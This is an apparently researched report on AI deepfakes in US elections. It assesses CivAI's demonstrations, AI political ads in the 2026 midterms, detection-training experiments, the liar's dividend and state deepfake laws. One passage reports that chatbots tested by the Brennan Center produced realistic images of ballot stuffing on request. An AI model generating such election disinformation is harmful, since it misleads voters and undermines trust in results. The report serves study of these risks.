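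Vote counts would also not measure damage to confidence in the vote. Greg Kimsey, the auditor who runs elections in Clark County, Washington, where CivAI made the fakes of Governor Inslee, considered distrust of results the larger problem. There was good reason to worry about this in 2024. That October, federal agencies attributed to Russia a fake video of someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania, in a statement included in CISA's *Election Threat Updates*. The statement does not mention AI, and local officials had already debunked the video. A video like this can do harm without keeping anyone from voting, because people who believe it may reject the result. CivAI's best-documented demonstrations focused on what happens before the polls close, so they illustrated distrust of results less well.

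### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns were using AI in ordinary advertising by the midterms of November 2026. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project called its estimate "almost certainly" low because AI is hard to detect, Xinhua reports. Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80 per cent of the ads, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

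Some of the ads closely resembled CivAI's smears. One showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Unlike CivAI's fakes, these ads had paid distribution. AI had made the images cheap to produce, but the ads still cost an average of more than $600,000 each, most of which presumably bought airtime.

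The AI-generated ads do not seem to have worked very well. After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans had suffered heavy losses and that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, had won his Senate race in Texas. This is evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and it was a bad year for Republicans generally.

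*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported stopping in October 2026. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them. A story in a legitimate outlet benefits from that outlet's readers and reputation, which a post from an unknown account lacks. The operation was worldwide, so it provides little evidence about American voters in particular, but it does weaken the argument that false content from unknown sources will go unread.

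Safeguards in popular chatbots remained weak. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center tested several between February and August 2026 and ran further tests in October. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, including their own. Given other prompts meant to create misinformation, several produced realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026).

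Chatbots could also misdirect voters by accident. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which most chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, were accurate 92 to 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. CivAI had worried about deliberate deception in languages that officials don't monitor, and unintentional chatbot errors pose a similar risk. The reach of these errors was limited, since only 8 per cent of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

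As of early December 2026, no AI-made posts about danger, dates or closures had been shown to keep a measurable number of Americans from voting in the midterms. It is too early to be sure that none did, because states can take months to finish updating their records of who voted. Researchers need those records to compare places that received a false report with similar places that did not.

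## Does watching a fake being made leave people better prepared?

Nobody appears to have tested whether CivAI's audiences became better at dealing with fakes. Experiments on other kinds of teaching suggest that people can learn to spot more fakes, but that the effects of brief lessons fade and that warnings alone also make people doubt genuine recordings. Election officials probably gain more from practising how to check a message than from learning to recognise a fake.

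CivAI's theory is that demonstrations persuade people that AI deception is real. In the Hermiston Herald article, Hansen told Krietzberg that a demonstration changes it from "something that might be real to something that's definitely real right now". He called the experience "not falsifiable because it's happening right there", apparently meaning that nobody could have staged it.

Krietzberg's reaction supports this. He had been writing about AI for months and already knew the information, but he wrote that the demonstration "had the desired effect" and left him suddenly terrified for his younger cousins. Josh Lowenthal, the California assembly member who agreed to be a target, told Pluribus News that the session was "a wake-up call for policymakers". Michael Moore, who ran the demonstration for Arizona's election officials, said that more people now tell him, "Oh wow, I really get it now."

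These testimonials are good evidence that the demonstrations hold people's attention and feel convincing, but they don't show what anyone did differently afterwards. Lowenthal had volunteered, Moore was describing his own training, and people who were bored or unconvinced had little reason to contact a reporter. An official can also feel she understands the threat and still give away her password the following month. A researcher could test whether the demonstrations change behavior by giving them to some election offices and an ordinary briefing to others, then sending all of them a fake request a few weeks later. Neither CivAI's accounts of its sessions nor the press coverage reports a test like this.

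Feeling informed about deepfakes is a poor guide to skill at detecting them. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (2026), 22 of the 24 participants knew the term "deepfake", and most were confident that they could detect one. Their answers, brain activity and eye movements did not differ reliably between real and fake videos. With only 24 people, the study could have missed a small difference.

### Warnings can make people doubt real videos

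In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow showed about 1,400 Americans a video of an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning, placed above the video, that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

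Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. It made people more suspicious of both videos but no better at telling them apart.

A second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. The 1,925 participants all knew his party, so the clip was likely to surprise them. Of those who saw the warning, 34.6 per cent agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2 per cent of those who did not. The warning, although true, also reduced the share who correctly said that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

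The warning appeared directly above the video, and its effect may be weaker when people see the video days or weeks later. Ternovski and colleagues also caution that they tested an alarmist message, and that other ways of informing people may work better. But CivAI's audiences get much the same message, that anyone can easily make a convincing fake, in a far more vivid form. This probably makes them more suspicious of real recordings at least some of the time.

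The presenter's commentary could matter a lot. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* describes an experiment in which 1,790 Americans read an alarmist article about disinformation, a balanced one, or nothing. The alarmist article increased support for heavy restrictions on online speech and lowered satisfaction with American democracy, though the effects were small. The balanced article cited the same research on the dangers but added evidence that false content has limited reach, and it had neither effect. CivAI could similarly follow its fake news page with evidence that such fakes seem to have changed little in 2024.

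More recent research on teaching people how deception works is also encouraging. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which US adults who read a briefing on the strategies behind misinformation judged claims better without becoming cynical. They were not asked to judge recordings. About 15 per cent of those assigned to the strategy briefings dropped out, compared with 8 per cent of the others, though the researchers calculated that this could not have reversed the direction of their main results.

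### Training works better, but may not last

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Participants judged 15 images right after the lesson and 15 others two weeks later.

| Lesson | Fakes identified | Real images identified | Fakes identified after two weeks |
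|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Game of finding the error | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Explanation of how AI makes images | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% |

Only the two sets of tips significantly improved people's ability to identify fakes, and after two weeks no lesson had a significant effect. The lesson closest to CivAI's approach, an explanation of how AI makes images, made people less willing to share fakes at first but did not significantly help them spot fakes. But that explanation was a single paragraph of text, which is a weak substitute for watching software generate an image of you in a jail cell.

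Suppose someone looks at 100 pictures, five of them fake. On the figures above, the illustrated tips would help that person catch less than one extra fake, but would also lead them to reject about four extra genuine pictures. The drop in accuracy on real images could be chance. Geissler and colleagues conclude that none of the lessons made people more sceptical of real images, but their tests were inconclusive.

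Longer training has produced more lasting results. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, gave 524 people a short video and practice questions with explained answers. Some learned general signs of a fake face, while others learned the typical flaws of one image generator. When people judged GPT-5 images and real photographs one at a time, general training barely changed their accuracy, from 75.1 to 75.7 per cent, while training specific to GPT-5 raised it from 82.0 to 93.9 per cent. General training also made people worse at recognising real photographs in the tests for three of the five generators.

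Five months later, 342 of the participants took another test, and their accuracy had not significantly declined. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so practice at taking the test may explain some of the improvement. The better method would also be hard to use outside a laboratory, because voters rarely know which generator made a picture.

Psychologists have also tried inoculation, which means showing people a weakened example of a deception and explaining how it works before they encounter a real one. A CivAI session is much like this. In *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes*, 297 people watched either an inoculation video or an unrelated one and then classified ten videos as real or fake. The inoculated group scored 0.625 standard deviations higher, so its average member outscored roughly 73 per cent of the control group.

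*Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation* (Zhang, Kim and Scott, 2025) compared a written warning with an interactive game about identifying deepfakes. Both made people find a political deepfake less credible and feel more inclined to debunk it. According to The Conversation, the test videos showed a fake Joe Biden and a fake Donald Trump talking about abortion. Since both videos were fake, the result can't show whether people had become more discerning or just more suspicious.

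Visitors to CivAI's Deepfake Sandbox make a fake themselves, and some research has studied learning this way. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments with 11,759 people, some of whom played a game in which they created and spread misinformation. Later reminders helped the benefits last. *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025) found that people thought more critically about an article while a tool was helping them, but that one session brought no lasting improvement. A single CivAI session would therefore probably need a follow-up.

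### Should people still count fingers?

In October 2024, Hansen told voters they could spot fakes by looking for the wrong number of fingers in images, "at least for now", and listening for robotic voices with "little stutters", Dwyer and Herndon reported for ABC News. This was reasonable advice at the time. Geissler and colleagues tested tips that also mentioned missing, extra and merged fingers, and these worked on pictures from generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E 3.

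Newer generators make different mistakes. Annotators working with Guo and colleagues found no misshapen teeth, odd pupils or mismatched earrings in 100 portraits made with GPT-5, but more than half looked too perfect. This may be why untrained people spotted GPT-5's faces more often than those from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. A list of flaws from one generator can therefore be useless for another, and a voter who counts five fingers and concludes that a picture is real would be worse off than one who never counted. The annotators studied only faces, so their work doesn't show how often GPT-5 gets fingers wrong.

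Voice clones have become harder to detect too. In February 2026, Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, released an ad with a clone of Governor Maura Healey's voice. Vermont Public's *AI campaign ad tests limits of 'deepfakes' in Massachusetts elections* describes only "an almost imperceptible robotic tinge" in the voice, and the reporter already knew it was fake.

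For the long term, Hansen advised people to listen to their gut. If something seems impossible and also makes you very angry, he said, it is probably not real. This advice works for a smear, but not for CivAI's fake notice about parking charges at polling places, which is neither impossible nor infuriating. Real events can also seem impossible and make people angry, especially when their own side looks bad.

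Trusting one's eyes can also hurt innocent people. Ternovski and colleagues recount how police accused a Pennsylvania woman of faking a video of high school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation.

A deepfake may influence viewers even when they recognise it as fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among people who realised the videos were fake.

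### The danger that people ignore something real

Jevin West raised the main objection to awareness campaigns at the Washington meeting where CivAI made its fakes of Governor Inslee. According to the Washington State Public Disclosure Commission, he most feared that nobody would respond to a real event because "the public has become so desensitized to fake images, fake audio, fake text".

Four months later, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent a crowd at one of her rallies. The crowd was real. Jackson and Conroy (2024) note in *Apocalypse later?* that thousands of people had seen it and that journalists had taken their own photographs. Some people online thought the photo must be fake because the side of Harris's plane did not reflect the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it. This accusation was easy to refute because there were so many witnesses, but a genuine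 phone video recorded by only one person would be much harder to defend.

Politicians can exploit this doubt. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake once the public knows that fakes exist. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2023) tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned of real scandals involving four politicians and then saw some of the politicians falsely call the stories misinformation. They report that the denials increased support for the politicians and worked better than apologising or staying silent.

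The denials worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video. This may change as people see more convincing fake videos. The three studies in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that people who suspected a video had been altered found it less credible, whether or not it had been. A politician may therefore be able to discredit a real recording just by raising the suspicion that it was altered.

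There is no evidence that CivAI's demonstrations contributed to any of this. In January 2021, two years before CivAI existed, some Trump supporters dismissed a genuine video of his concession as a deepfake. CivAI has also reached far fewer people than news coverage of deepfakes. The objection would become more serious if millions of voters saw demonstrations like CivAI's. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, suggests showing people AI-made content to teach them what AI can do, but warns that doing so in Sudan might increase scepticism.

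### Calling back

Officials can avoid much of this problem by following a procedure. Suppose a county clerk gets a call from someone who sounds like the state's security chief and wants a password. The clerk hangs up and calls the security chief on a number from the office's own directory. The clerk can't rely on the number displayed on the incoming call, because callers can fake it, as Steve Kramer did in his New Hampshire robocalls. The clerk never has to judge whether the voice sounded right, and if the request was genuine, checking it has taken only a couple of minutes.

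Some evidence suggests that officials can learn to do this. *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) describes Arizona's two-day tabletop exercise in December 2023, with participants from 14 of the state's 15 counties. In one scenario, election offices received a fake recording of a state official telling them to keep polling places open because of a nonexistent court order. The organisers mostly waited until the end of the second day to reveal which materials were AI-made. By then, many participants were asking callers for credentials and confirming information in group chats with the secretary of state's office and the police.

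This is the organisers' own account, with no comparison group, and nobody reports testing the same people months later. The participants also learned by dealing with fakes under pressure, which is different from watching Hansen make one. A demonstration might still persuade an office that such a procedure is worth the effort. In early 2024 CivAI was working on a toolkit of concrete safety steps for governments.

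Voters have fewer ways to check, since they can't phone the governor to ask about a recording. They can look up a supposed polling place closure on the election office's website, but a voter who believes the false post has no reason to look. Harris and colleagues advise offices to use a .gov address so that voters can recognise the real site.

### Did the demonstrations change any laws?

It's hard to see what CivAI's demonstration changed in Washington, even though the state looks like the best case for policy influence. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission adopted its rules on synthetic media on 23 May 2024, a month after the session, and its announcement, *Public Disclosure Commission approves rules for deepfakes in political ads* (2024), mentions that the April speakers showed how easily people can make a convincing fake. But a 2023 law had already required the rules, staff had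 a draft ready by the day of the demonstration, and the final rules kept the draft's main requirements.

In Massachusetts, the legislature's technology committee advanced a new bill in October 2025, more than a year after Hansen's session at the State House. Massachusetts Senate's *An Act to protect against election misinformation* (2025) would ban falsehoods meant to deceive people about when, where and how to vote within 90 days of an election. Senator Barry Finegold's 2024 proposal had covered only deepfakes of candidates and parties, so the new bill is closer to the lies about voting that CivAI demonstrates. That might reflect CivAI's influence, but false voting information was a familiar problem long before CivAI, and a different senator introduced the new bill. The bill exempts satire, which is what Shortsleeve's campaign called its fake Healey ad. It was still pending in February 2026.

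California acted before CivAI's recorded session there. California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *AB 2839* dates the bill's introduction to 15 February 2024, some 15 months before Lowenthal's demonstration in Sacramento. The bill banned certain deceptive AI-made election material in the 120 days before a vote and required candidates to label fakes of themselves. Its sponsor, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, later co-hosted the CivAI session, so the organisation was clearly already convinced of the need for regulation. The Arizona Capitol Times reported in October 2025 that the law had been struck down in court, along with another California law that restricted what online platforms could host.

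A state that passed a deepfake law after seeing a demonstration might well have passed it anyway, because many states were passing such laws. West told the Washington commissioners in April 2024 that about ten other states had deepfake laws, and by May 2025 Montana had become the 25th state with one for elections. Most of these states have no recorded CivAI session. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) notes that most of the laws only require campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

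Arizona passed two deepfake laws in 2024. One requires a label on deepfakes in the 90 days before an election and fines creators who ignore a court $10 a day. The other lets a candidate ask a judge to declare a picture or video fake, and its author said that nobody had needed to enforce it in 2024. CivAI's tool spread further among Arizona's election officials than anywhere else on record, but it doesn't seem to have reached the legislature. In October 2025 Priya Sundareshan, the state Senate's minority leader, told the Arizona Capitol Times that she hadn't known how advanced the technology had become.
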